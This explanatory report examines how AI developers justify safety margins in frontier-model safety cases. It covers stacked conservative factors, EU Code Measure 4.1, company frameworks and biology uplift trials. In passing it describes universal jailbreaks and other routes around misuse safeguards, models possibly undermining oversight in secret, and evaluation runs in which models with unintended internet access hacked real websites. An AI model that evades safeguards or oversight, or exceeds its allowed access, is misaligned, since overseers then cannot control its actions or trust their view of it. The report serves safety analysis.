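# How AI developers justify safety margins built from several evaluation and mitigation factors

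## What is a safety margin in a case for an AI model?

A safety margin is the distance between an estimated risk, or an estimated capability, and the level that counts as unacceptable. Engineers have long used such margins. They make a bridge stronger than its heaviest expected load requires because they don't know the load, the steel or the workmanship exactly. Developers of large general-purpose AI models now claim similar margins. Before releasing a model that might help someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid, a developer argues that the risk is acceptable and would stay acceptable even if some of its estimates were wrong.

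Developers usually build a safety margin from several cautious choices. For example, they may interpret an unclear test result in the more worrying way and also assume their protections will work less well than they did in testing. A stacked margin is the total margin a developer claims from these choices. How reliable that total is depends on which uncertainty each choice addresses and where the choice enters the calculation.

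### The safety case

In a safety case, the people responsible for a system set out their evidence and explain step by step why it shows that the system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, and the automotive and healthcare industries have since adopted it. The developer bears the burden of proof. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) assume that a system is unsafe until someone convincingly argues otherwise. The case has to show that the system is acceptably safe, so a list of good practices the developer followed is not enough.

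*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) builds such a case for cyberattacks from claims, arguments and evidence. The top claim, that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, is too broad to test, so an argument breaks it into narrower claims. One is that the model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure. A further argument replaces that claim with the claim that the model scores below apprentice level on a set of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to retrieve a string hidden in a target system. The model's scores on these exercises are the evidence for that last claim.

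Each of these steps adds an assumption, such as that the exercises resemble real attacks. The template also lists defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a claim if true. One is that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model does badly on.

Claims in the template are either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues leave the task of assigning them probabilities to later work. Because a safety margin needs a scale, a case built on the template can include one only where a claim compares two quantities, such as a test score and its limit, or expected harm and the maximum acceptable harm.

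Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering and law, object that safety cases for AI models mostly justify a release once the model exists. In other industries, the case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. This matters a good deal for margins because a figure calculated on release day describes the model, protections and attackers of that day, all of which change. They also find that the cyber template offers evidence for its claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

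### Two arguments for an AI model

The simpler argument is inability, meaning that the model could not do the harm even without protections. The cyber template relies only on this argument. Its margin is the gap in capability between the best performance the evaluators could get out of the model and the performance that would worry them. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to rely on inability, but expected the argument to stop working as models crossed the capability limits.

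When a model is too capable for that, the developer has to argue that its safeguards make the harm unlikely enough. A safeguard is a measure that makes a deployed model harder to misuse, such as training the model to refuse, running classifiers over its inputs and outputs, or banning accounts. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out this argument for a hypothetical developer. It first concedes that the pre-mitigation model, the version without safeguards, would give real help to a novice attacker. The developer then uses a red team, people who look for failures in the safeguards before attackers do, and records how long they need to get harmful requests answered. From those times, the developer estimates how much harm the post-mitigation model, the version with safeguards, would add, so the margin in this argument is measured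 as an amount of harm.

Buhl and colleagues describe two other arguments, that a capable model reliably behaves well and that other AI systems have assessed it as safe. In 2024, they judged that neither argument had well-established methods to support it.

### Threshold, uplift and margin

The threshold is the level of risk or capability at which the assessor judges the risk unacceptable. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Clymer and colleagues use an expected harm, T, which a developer could measure in deaths or financial damage per year. Goemans and colleagues decline to give a number. They argue that nobody can yet reliably evaluate a quantitative threshold for these models, and that attaching one to test results would suggest more rigour than exists.

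A model does not have to answer for harm that would have happened anyway. Uplift is how much the model raises an actor's chance of causing harm over what the actor could do without it. Clymer and colleagues carry the idea over to total expected harm and define it as a difference:

uplift = risk with the safeguarded model − risk with no model

Other assessors state uplift as a ratio rather than an absolute increase, and the two can give very different impressions. Suppose a model triples an attacker's chance of success. That adds 2 in 1,000 if the chance was 1 in 1,000, but only 2 in a million if it was 1 in a million. Comparing a threshold in one form with an uplift in the other requires knowing the starting risk.

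The margin has the same two forms. With a threshold T and an estimate R:

margin as a difference = T − R

margin as a ratio = T / R

If the threshold is 1 unit of expected harm and the estimate is 0.2 units, the safety margin is 0.8 units as a difference or 5 as a ratio. The ratio means that the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of 5 before the risk became unacceptable. Ratios are convenient when the estimate is a product of several uncertain numbers, because errors in those numbers also multiply. Differences are safer to use when several risks add up. Four separate routes to harm, each estimated at 0.2 units, would each have a ratio of 5, but together they total 0.8 units, which lowers the ratio to 1.25 against the same threshold. Goemans and colleagues therefore require the full case to include a separate claim that risks which are acceptable individually are also acceptable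 in total.

A safety margin expressed as a ratio of capability scores is harder to interpret. If a model solves 20% of a set of test tasks and the limit is 60%, the margin on the test is a factor of 3. The difference in harm could be larger or smaller than that, because the test doesn't measure how much more damage a model would do at 60% than at 20%.

Older industries do not agree on the term either. An OECD text on nuclear plants calls safety margin "a fuzzy term" and notes that people accept the idea of a distance between two values but are less clear about which two. In one common nuclear usage, the margin runs from the regulator's acceptance limit to the point at which a barrier fails. That margin begins where the AI developer's margin ends, and nobody has measured where the failure point lies for AI models. IADC's *Safety Margin*, an entry in a drilling industry lexicon, gives a definition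 from the International Maritime Organization under which a margin consists of adjustments that compensate for uncertain methods and assumptions, not a distance. AI safety cases use both senses, sometimes in the same sentence, so a reader has to check whether a stated margin is the distance that remains or the adjustments already made.

### Where a margin can sit

A best estimate is the value an assessor thinks most accurate, with no deliberate caution added. A conservative assumption departs from the best estimate in a chosen direction, so that if the assumption is wrong, the true risk is lower than estimated. Viktorov, in *Safety margins in deterministic safety analysis*, describes the overall margin of a nuclear plant as a sum of several components. In a case for an AI model, the components can appear in three places.

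A developer can build in a safety margin by using pessimistic values in its risk estimate. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the assumptions in their risk model are false, but say that all of them can be made conservative. For example, they assume that an attacker gains nothing from answered requests beyond a fixed number per day, and they advise setting that number at an upper bound.

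The developer can leave a buffer by setting its working limit below the threshold. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the buffer covers a year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps), as well as further training. Once the gains exceed the buffer, the developer has to write a new case.

A developer can create a safety margin by counting on only part of the protection that its tests appear to show. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the main safeguard test has to give a lower bound on how effective the safeguards are. One reason to believe it does is that the red team is more competent than the novices it stands in for.

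An invented case shows how the three combine. The threshold is again 1 unit of expected harm.

| Where the caution sits | Without added caution | With added caution | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input: harm the model would add with no safeguards | 1 unit | 2 units | 2 |
| Safeguards: share of that harm that still gets through | 5% | 10% | 2 |
| Buffer: highest estimate the developer will accept | 1 unit | 0.2 units | 5 |

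The best estimate is 5% of 1 unit, or 0.05 units. The cautious estimate is 10% of 2 units, or 0.2 units, which just meets the working limit. The threshold is 5 times the cautious estimate and 20 times the best estimate, and both factors are correct. If a developer reports the factor of 20 and then cites its pessimistic inputs as extra reassurance, it counts those inputs twice, because the factor of 20 already includes their effect.

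A less visible form of double counting occurs when a safety case presents two responses to the same doubt as separate protections against separate problems. Evaluators worry about the elicitation gap, the difference between what a model showed in a test and what it could do with better prompting, tools or further training. Goemans and colleagues first address this gap within the evaluation, where they ask for repeated rounds of prompting, tool-building and training until the gains tail off. They then address what is left by setting "sufficiently conservative capability thresholds". This design is reasonable because the lower threshold catches what the testing missed, but both steps address the same gap.

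Suppose the developer in the table doubled the input to allow for the elicitation gap, and justifies the buffer by saying that the gap might be larger than a factor of 2. The three factors then cover only two sources of uncertainty, and the remaining factor of 10 (the 5 and the other 2) is not all free for other surprises, such as a new way round the safeguards. A reader who takes the doubled input as the whole allowance for the gap will overestimate the remaining margin, even though the table's arithmetic is correct. If the model without safeguards would really add 10 units of harm, and the safeguards work as well as they did in testing, the true risk is 0.5 units. The threshold is then only twice the true risk, which leaves a factor of 2 for other surprises.

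Clymer and colleagues warn against adding caution everywhere without regard for overlap, because evaluations that are too conservative risk "crying wolf" and burden companies without improving safety.

### Measure 4.1 of the EU Code of Practice

In Europe, the margin is also a regulatory matter. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice of July 2025 is a voluntary tool for meeting them. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. For providers that sign, however, the chapter makes a safety margin part of the decision to release a model.

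Measure 4.1, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page gives in full, requires providers to use a safety margin when they assess "systemic" risks, broadly those of large-scale harm from the most capable models. For each risk, the provider normally defines measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and explains how it will use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It then applies the tiers, with a safety margin, to each risk and to the overall risk. Under Measure 4.2, it may go ahead only if the result is acceptable.

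The margin has to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and has to take account of possible limitations, changes and uncertainties in:

- the sources of the risk, for example a model that becomes more capable after the assessment
- the assessment, for example tests that under-elicit the model, or a poor record of accuracy in similar assessments
- the safety and security mitigations, for example safeguards that someone circumvents or switches off.

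These doubts correspond fairly well to the places where a provider can add a margin. Later capability gains are a natural reason to leave a buffer, weak testing is a reason to use pessimistic inputs, and the fallibility of mitigations is a reason to withhold credit for them. The measure does not match them up this way, though, and the items on its list can overlap. If users discover six months after release that a new scaffold makes the model much better at finding software flaws, the model has become more capable since the assessment, but the assessment also under-elicited it. A provider could allow for this single event twice, once under later capability gains and once under weak testing.

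Measure 4.1 gives no number for the margin and no rule for combining the allowances. A single number could not apply to every case, because Measure 3.4 lets providers express a risk estimate in words such as "moderate" or "critical", and a numerical margin can't be applied to a word. Providers must report the details of their margins to the EU's AI Office, but developers can describe them as loosely as the Code does. For example, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary of how it meets the Code, but gives no figure.

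## What margins do AI developers claim?

The EU's Code leaves the size of the safety margin to the provider, so readers have to look for it in what developers publish. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a framework that names dangerous capabilities and describes what the company will do as its models approach them. In these frameworks, developers rarely give the margin as a number. More often, they describe it as a distance on a capability test, as a rule for doubtful cases or with a word such as "low". Anthropic has used all of these since 2023.

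### Anthropic's compute buffer

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, took effect in September 2023. It included a margin called the "6x scaling buffer", measured in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The policy's tests were meant to give warning while a model was still at least a sixfold increase in compute away from a dangerous capability.

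A developer can match a buffer of this kind to its testing schedule. Suppose it tests a model after every fourfold increase in compute. If the model only just passes one test, its compute can still grow fourfold before the next, so a sixfold buffer leaves a factor of 1.5 for errors. The calculation works only if the developer can predict how capability grows with compute.

Anthropic could not confidently establish its safety buffer in one domain. In an October 2024 review, still published with the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company reported that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in that domain to establish the buffer and had relied instead on observation and "rough predictions". Anthropic thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale at the time, but said numerical predictions might become necessary later.

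The same review says that some evaluations left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. If that left an elicitation gap, the real buffer was smaller than the sixfold distance Anthropic measured, though Anthropic considered substantial under-elicitation unlikely. Anthropic also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. This may well have improved the tests, but the same buffer protects less over the longer interval because a model can gain more capability in that time.

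### "Sufficiently far below" a threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) matched the company's protections to capability thresholds. It committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels. It grouped those measures into AI Safety Level (ASL) standards. ASL-2 was the baseline, and ASL-3 added stronger safeguards against misuse and stronger security for the model's weights, the learned parameters that a thief could use to run the model without safeguards.

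Anthropic's threshold for weapons was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model could stay under the ASL-2 standard if it was far enough below that threshold. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet as having been "sufficiently far below" it, but does not give a distance.

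Figures that Anthropic published later give an idea of what the phrase meant in practice. They come from a trial in which people planned how to acquire a bioweapon, with or without a model's help. Anthropic set an ASL-3 threshold for the trial at 2.8 times the unaided group's score.

| Model | Uplift in the trial | Threshold ÷ uplift | Protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.53 | 1.8 | ASL-2 |
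| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.70 | 1.6 | ASL-2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.53 | 1.1 | ASL-3 |

On this trial, a ratio of 1.6 was far enough below the threshold and a ratio of 1.1 was not. Anthropic also used other tests and expert opinion, so it has not adopted either figure as a rule. The figures are still more informative than the phrase, because an outsider can compare the next model with them.

### The precautionary activation of ASL-3

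Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under ASL-3 protections, although it had not determined that the model needed them. According to Anthropic, the model did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some proxy tasks for weapons work, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. The company could no longer rule out that ASL-3 was necessary. It had already planned to use these protections for its next most advanced model, partly to have them ready before they were required and partly to start learning from using them. It reserved the right to return to ASL-2 if further evaluation showed that the model was below the ASL-3 threshold.

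Anthropic conservatively assumed that Opus 4 had crossed the capability threshold, without knowing whether it had. This assumption added a safety margin only if the model was in fact below the threshold, because its protections were then stronger than it needed. If the model had crossed the threshold, the protections were only what the policy required. Anthropic therefore could not say how large the margin was.

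This kind of margin also shrinks as models improve. Anthropic has required ASL-3 safeguards for every later model with general capabilities at least similar to those of Opus 4. In February 2026, it still had "high uncertainty" about whether these models met the threshold for helping people make known weapons. In the system card (the test report published with a model) for Claude Opus 5, a more recent model, Anthropic states that it treats the model as having this capability. The safeguards that were a precaution in 2025 are probably now an ordinary requirement for such a model rather than extra caution.

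### Risk Reports and the "strong argument"

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July 2026, keeps the capability thresholds but no longer ties them to fixed safety levels. Instead, it recommends that any developer whose model reaches a threshold make "a strong argument" that the harm will not become significantly more likely. No numerical buffer replaces the sixfold one.

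The recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them unilaterally. It plans to keep its protections against known chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as ASL-3. It expects these protections to meet the industry standard too, but does not guarantee this, because attackers adapt.

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Each report must describe the risk that remains after mitigations and say whether the benefits justify it. Comparing risk with benefits makes a margin harder to define. The earlier policy referred to an acceptable level of risk, though Anthropic had not put a number on it. Under the comparison, the acceptable level can rise when the expected benefits do, so the margin can change even if the model and its safeguards stay the same.

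Anthropic also reports risk against two baselines. Absolute risk is the level that would result if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's, while marginal risk is what Anthropic's models add to the risk from other developers' models. A safeguards case measures uplift against a third baseline, a world without the model. If a competitor already sells an equally dangerous model, the marginal risk could be close to zero even though the absolute risk is high. In that case, the policy requires Anthropic to acknowledge the high absolute risk. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

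One threshold in the policy does include numbers. Anthropic will treat AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation appears to have doubled the rate of AI progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company believed AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. That description could fit a speed-up of 20% or 90%, which would leave very different margins.

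The evidence behind such a rating can also be weak. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low" in February. METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the evidence did not adequately support the rating. It objected in particular to Anthropic's reliance on a small survey about how staff used the model.

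### How Anthropic reached "very low but not negligible"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first under the new policy, rates the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". Anthropic reached this rating by combining findings about the attacker, the models and the safeguards.

The report starts with the threat, concentrating on individuals and small groups with modest resources and on biological agents that could cause a pandemic. Anthropic expects an attack of this kind to take months to prepare, and a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. The company is therefore most worried about universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past the safeguards on nearly any question in the domain, especially those that don't degrade the answers. It is less worried about methods that work only briefly or make the answers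 worse.

Anthropic's assumption about short-lived jailbreaks is not conservative. These jailbreaks would matter much more than it assumes if a novice could get a useful plan in one session and carry it out alone. The company acknowledges that it cannot take a confident view on whether a novice could do this. It says its classifiers are also meant to block brief requests, but it is less confident of the protection in that scenario.

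Anthropic makes an inability argument for its models under ASL-2, the most capable of which was Claude Sonnet 4, but not for those under ASL-3, the most capable of which was Claude Opus 4.6. The uplift figure of 2.53, just under the threshold, is for Opus 4. Anthropic did not repeat the trial on Opus 4.6 because it reserves such trials for models that might qualify for ASL-2. Its ASL-3 models exceeded the stated threshold on two virology tasks.

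The rating for the stronger models therefore depends mainly on the safeguards and on how rare serious attempts are. Besides the classifiers, Anthropic lists a bounty of up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak (more than 100 people took part in an average month), firms that search the dark web for jailbreaks and stolen access keys, and security for the model weights. It also lists exceptions to the classifiers. One life sciences company could have up to 10,000 users without them, a few hundred other users were exempt, and a version for people with US security clearances did not require them.

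Anthropic next goes through the ways in which an attacker might still get sustained help. It judges each one in words.

| Route to sustained help | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
| A publicly known universal jailbreak | the most likely route, but such jailbreaks are "rare" |
| A jailbreak the attacker finds alone | "plausible", but extensive testing finds few, and most make the answers worse |
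| A jailbreak bought from someone else | "unlikely", because several things have to happen together |
| A trusted user's exemption | "unlikely, though not implausible" |
| Theft of the weights by the attacker | "very challenging" for most attackers |
| Weights that someone else stole and released | "unlikely" |
| Redacted | redacted |
| Harmless-looking questions that add up | "unlikely" |

For the most likely route, Anthropic had expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. By February, it knew of none since May 2025, but it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the jailbreaks that testers reported privately. It weighs these findings and concludes that such jailbreaks are rare.

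The forecast is the closest thing in the argument to a measured failure rate, but Anthropic does not convert it into a share of harm prevented. If a jailbreak worked on one day in ten, the safeguards might not prevent nine-tenths of the harm, because an attacker with a three-month project would still have about nine days to ask questions. The value of those nine days depends on how much a novice gains from short periods of help, which Anthropic could not say with confidence.

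Anthropic ranks the routes by likelihood, gives a reason for discounting each, and describes the overall risk in a phrase. It doesn't multiply the factors, but it comes closest to doing so on the black-market route, where it argues that several necessary events are unlikely to occur together. It also makes no allowance for risk adding up across separate routes. If eight independent routes each had a 1% chance of succeeding in a year, the chance that at least one succeeded would be nearly 8%. The true chances may be far smaller, but the combined chance would still be higher than the chance for any single route. An outsider can't assess the redacted route at all.

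The wording also makes it hard to tell how much the margin changes when a developer cuts back a protection. In May 2025, Anthropic described offline monitoring, a slower and more thorough check of conversations after the event, as "an important backstop". By the following February, it had given the measure less priority because the results had not been useful enough to act on. If the measure did little, cutting it back makes little difference, but the earlier safety case then contained less protection than its list of layers suggested. With a numerical estimate, Anthropic would have to change the figure or explain why it stayed the same.

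The phrase also reflects how sure Anthropic is, as its rating for novel weapons shows. The company considered Opus 4.6 not yet capable enough to give well-resourced teams substantial help with such weapons, and its main mitigation was to keep monitoring capabilities. In one trial with biology experts, the average plan contained 5.6 critical failures, more than the 1.8 that Anthropic required to rule out the danger. Yet Anthropic rated this risk higher, as "low" with "substantial uncertainty", because the weapons could do more damage and it had not worked out in detail how a model might help.

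### The August report and the move to "low"

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had not run on its contractors' conversations with the models from May 2025 to April 2026, a period that includes the publication of the February report. A rating that credits classifiers with most of the protection does not hold for traffic that never passes through them, however well they perform in tests. A safeguard's measured strength and its coverage are therefore separate factors in a margin. The gap does not mean that anyone misused the models, and contractors are a much smaller group than the public.

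In the same report, Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). The rating went from "very low but not negligible" in February to "low" in August. The report covered Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2, up to 15 July.

Here, the company set out its reasoning more formally than for weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the structure. Anthropic first separates three sources of risk: misalignment that arises naturally and causes harm by one of eight listed pathways, misalignment that arises naturally and causes harm in some other way, and misalignment that someone engineers. It then divides the first source into three kinds of misalignment and treats the risk from each as a product:

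risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm not prevented

The post reconstructs the ratings as follows.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance | Harm | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | high | low | low |
| Unknown, severe, across many kinds of input | very low | not rated | somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe, only in particular contexts | low, rated together with harm | see left | low |

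The formula multiplies its factors, but these entries are words, so nobody can calculate the product without first assigning them numbers. In the first row, if "high" stands for 1 and "low" means a tenth of the worst case, the product is 1 in 100. If "low" means a hundredth instead, the product is 1 in 10,000, which is smaller by a factor of 100.

Many of the ratings rest on one claim. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be able to undermine its oversight in secret, so it would probably have seen signs of any severe misalignment. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company accepts that several other claims would fail if this one did. The blogger doubts that Anthropic would notice, pointing out that it ran evaluations in which its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, including three cases of hacking real websites, and discovered this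 only in a later review.

Anthropic's claims about the eight pathways would by themselves support a rating of "very low". According to thezvi, Anthropic says it chose "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had grown. But the company also rates the risk from engineered misalignment as low. Total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so, as thezvi notes, this alone would put the overall rating at "low" or above. If so, the apparent one-step safety margin adds no caution to the overall rating.

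The system cards use the same words, but not always consistently. Anthropic rates the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5, released after the report's coverage date, as "very low". It argues that the model shows no new worrying traits and is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose risk it had also assessed as "very low". In the Claude Fable 5 system card, however, Anthropic wrote that its overall assessment "remains that risk is low". This may only be loose wording, and a report on several models need not match a card for one. But readers need to know which word applies if the difference between "low" and "very low" is the margin.

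For weapons, the cards now focus on a further threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel agents. Anthropic judges that Opus 5 has not reached it. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the later Claude Mythos 5.1, urges the company to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties and to run more trials with people. The margin below CB-2 is again a distance in capability, so it depends on tests that can still distinguish between the models.

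### OpenAI's rule for doubtful cases

OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" and gives one example. In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Anthropic did the same with Opus 4.

The framework has three tiers for each main risk. For cyberattacks and weapons, the wording of the second and third tiers follows the High and Critical levels in OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the second weapons tier if it gives novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats. It reaches the third if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological threat without human intervention.

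OpenAI gives two reasons to lean towards the higher tier. First, it treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound, to allow for the elicitation gap. Second, its automated tests can help show that a model is below a threshold, but a high score does not prove that the model has crossed it. For a final decision, the company adds expert red teaming, outside evaluations and "a holistic judgment".

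The size of this margin depends on how good the tests are. If they are imprecise, OpenAI will be unable to rule out a tier for many models that are well below it, and the margin will be large. With very good tests, it will reclassify only models close to the threshold, and the margin will be small. A developer could therefore claim a large margin because it knows little about its models. The rule also fails if evaluators miss a capability and believe they have ruled it out, because the model then stays in the lower tier. OpenAI treats results as lower bounds to prevent this, but the framework does not specify how much to add to them.

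Once OpenAI places a model in a higher tier, it still has to decide whether safeguards reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, and it also considers "appropriate safety margins" when making this decision. OpenAI defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, but does not set a maximum probability for such an event. It has to record why it accepts a risk and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. This record could help an auditor identify what the margin depends on.

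The baseline also affects how cautious a threshold is. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. Anthropic, in its threshold for novel weapons, gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example. The same help may seem larger when compared with the 2021 tools than with the 2023 models, so the older baseline makes the same threshold more cautious. For manipulation, OpenAI has no settled tiers from which to measure a margin and calls its approach "exploratory".

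### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind defines critical capability levels, at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and sets an alert threshold below each one. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company examines it more closely and prepares a response. In 2025, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for assistance with cyberattacks, but the company judged that it had not reached the critical level.

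Setting an alert threshold below the critical level applies the compute buffer to test results. An advantage is that the developer chooses the threshold before it sees the score, but the remaining margin shrinks as scores rise above the threshold. Suppose the alert is at 50% of a set of tasks and the dangerous level corresponds to 80%. A model that scores 52% has 28 percentage points left and one that scores 75% has only 5, yet both are "above the alert threshold and below the critical level". To know the current margin, a reader needs the score and the developer's estimate of where the critical level lies on the same test.

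### The claims side by side

| Developer and date | Unit of margin | Stated size | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 policy | training compute | factor of 6 | warning before a model reaches a dangerous capability |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | distance below a capability threshold | "sufficiently far"; no number stated | baseline protections are enough for a weaker model |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | stronger protections than the model may need | not stated | could not rule out that it needed them |
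| Anthropic, February 2026, known weapons | rating in words | "very low but not negligible"; no number stated | effective public jailbreaks are rare and other routes are unlikely |
| Anthropic, as thezvi relates, August 2026, misalignment | rating in words | "low" instead of "very low"; no number stated | greater uncertainty |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | risk tier | "appropriate"; no number stated | could not rule out a higher tier; better elicitation may follow |
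| Google DeepMind, 2025 | distance between an alert threshold and a critical level | no general figure stated | early warning |

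## How does a capability evaluation support a margin?

When a developer claims that a model is well below a dangerous level, the claim usually starts with a test score. Evaluators can't run a real weapons project to see whether a model helps, so they set a safer task and infer the danger from the result. They get from the score to a distance in four steps:

1. They choose a proxy task, which resembles part of the harmful activity.
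2. They elicit the best performance they can from the model.
3. They compare the result with what people achieve without the model, or with what experts achieve.
4. They allow for abilities that the test did not bring out and for later improvement.

Alert thresholds and compute buffers are part of the fourth step. If the earlier steps produce a score that is too low, developers measure the buffer from the wrong starting point.

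### What a low score can rule out

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. A model that fails a rule-out test is below the dangerous level, while a model that passes a rule-in test has crossed it. Rule-in tests are much harder to build and run. To claim that a model is some distance below the dangerous level, a developer needs rule-out tests, because a model could fail a very demanding rule-in test and still be dangerous.

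In two tests on long virology tasks, a score below 50% rules the capability out, a score above 80% rules it in, and a score in between calls for more evaluation. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55% on one task and 63.5% on the other, so neither test ruled the capability out. Anthropic noted that the model was below the 80% cutoff and, with other evidence, kept it under the baseline protections.

Rule-out tests also stop being useful as models improve. On a set of virology questions with images, experts averaged 22.1%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten that score before Opus 4 was released. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that models have overtaken experts on most public multiple-choice tests of this kind. On those tests, a developer can no longer report that its model falls short of experts, even if the model is still far from being able to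 help with a real attack.

A large gap between a score and its limit can also be misleading, because it is a safety margin only if the score rises with the capability. Opus 4 beat the experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, ten below the limit of 27. But its weaker predecessor beat them on 18, and Anthropic considered the scoring unreliable because people marked the answers.

### The planning trial for Claude Opus 4

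An uplift trial avoids some of these problems by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. Such trials are expensive and were rare when Anthropic released Opus 4. Of the seven developers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), only Anthropic had reported one.

Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a rubric. The control group averaged 25% ± 13%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11% and the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13%. Anthropic divided each Claude group's score by the control score and compared the resulting uplifts, 1.70 and 2.53, with its limit of 2.8. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical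 failure.

Anthropic based the limit on an analysis of the threat. It concluded that a total uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk, and that 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. It described a similar limit for the trial as conservative, because a written plan leaves out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. That description is reasonable if models help more with planning than with laboratory work.

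The trial could not have shown an uplift of 5, the level of concern, because the control group scored 25% and a perfect score would have been only 4 times as high. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 therefore does not show that the model was only halfway to that level. Anthropic also gave an absolute figure for concern, a gain of 0.8, but the largest possible gain in this trial was 0.75. Since neither figure could be reached, only the lower limit could distinguish one model from another.

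The groups were also small, and Sonnet 4's apparently clear pass depends on what the ± figures mean, which Anthropic's description of the trial does not explain. If they are the spread of scores among about nine participants, a rough 95% interval for Sonnet 4's uplift ends at about 2.5, below the limit. If they are already 95% intervals around the averages, it ends at about 3.0, above the limit. Anthropic used the central value, along with its other tests. That value may itself be low, because the trial tested an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one.

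### A trial in a laboratory

The planning trial could not show whether a novice would succeed in the laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this between June and August 2025 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models had no safety classifiers running.

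The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together serve as a proxy for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers who judged the results did not know which participants had used a model. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 participants with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

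This result would give a developer only weak evidence of no uplift, because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the actual rates, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with models got further on average, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

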